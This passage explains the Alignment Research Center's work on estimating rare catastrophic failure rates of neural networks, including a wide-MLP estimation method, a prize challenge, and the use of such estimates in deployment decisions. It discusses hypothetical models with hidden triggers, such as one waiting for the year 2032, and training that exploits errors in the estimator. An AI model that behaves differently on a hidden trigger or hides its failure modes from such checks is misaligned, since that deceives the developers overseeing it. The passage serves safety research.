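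The main result so far is for simple networks with random parameters. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated the average output without running the network. Their method uses exact formulas that exist for some averages. For instance, if a neuron computes $\max(0,z)$ and $z$ follows a standard bell curve, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The method carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, including their averages, correlations and, for greater accuracy, measures of how far they depart from a bell curve.

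For networks with a fixed number of layers and a certain class of neurons, the researchers proved that a precise enough estimate takes less computation than sampling does, by a factor of $n$, the number of neurons per layer. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

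The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost a hundred times lower. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

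In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, particularly for deeper networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* described a second phase that used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and had a deadline of October 17.

### Why trained networks are harder

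The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for networks with random parameters, but useful models are trained. According to the paper, training can make subtle departures from a bell curve important, and the current method would ignore them. The center hopes to give the method "advice" about which departures to track, and to update the advice at each training step.

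A logic puzzle shows why it matters how a model was trained. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which a random input meets with probability 7/8. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimated failure rate of $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million. This is the correct average over randomly generated puzzles, even though counting the solutions of a particular one may be practically impossible. But if training favored a puzzle with unusually many solutions, the estimate would be too low, and this might not be detectable from the finished model alone. A program that followed the training could account for the selection, and might also get around obfuscation.

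This part of the plan is still mostly an idea. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, says that the center doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial example of turning a network's structure into advice.

### Using an estimate

A reliable estimate of a model's failure rate could help a developer decide whether to deploy it. A model that fails catastrophically once in ten billion decisions has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over a billion decisions. The developer might reasonably refuse to release it even if it had passed every test. Under Hubinger's calculation from a uniform prior, a model would need about nine billion training steps without a failure to bring the risk down to the same 10%.

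The developer could also train the model to lower the estimate. Because the estimate could include dangers that never appear in the training sample, this training could reduce them. The center would combine it with an adversary that searches for input distributions with high estimated risk. A red team that usually fails still has some small chance of success, and training could lower that chance before the team ever succeeds.

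Training could also exploit errors in the estimate. In the example with five neurons, making one neuron activate a tenth as often would cut the estimate to a tenth. But this might not affect the one input in ten million that activates all five neurons and causes almost all the failures. The method therefore has to remain accurate while training pushes the model toward the method's errors, as Christiano warned about transparency tools.

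Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution $D$. Suppose the five neurons are independent, but each is active on 10% of inputs in deployment instead of 1%. The failure rate rises from one in ten billion to one in 100,000, so a billion decisions would produce about 10,000 catastrophes. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that waits for the year 2032. Such a model might have a tiny failure rate on today's inputs and fail constantly later.

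Developers need a distribution that gives realistic dangers a reasonable weight, which requires some idea of what those dangers look like. If they instead widened the distribution to cover every possible input uniformly, each prompt would get almost no weight because there are so many. A real trigger would then add so little to the estimate that even extremely rare false alarms from the detector could hide it.

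Some of the missing knowledge can come from ordinary data. The Alignment Research Center is willing to use samples to estimate how often people ask for homework help, because nobody has optimized those questions to fool a developer, whereas training might optimize a model to do so. The problem is harder when a model contains information its developers lack about a particular future opportunity, such as an input containing the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The center hopes to include any information the model contains about its future inputs in the estimate, but by May 2026 it had spent very little time on real input distributions.
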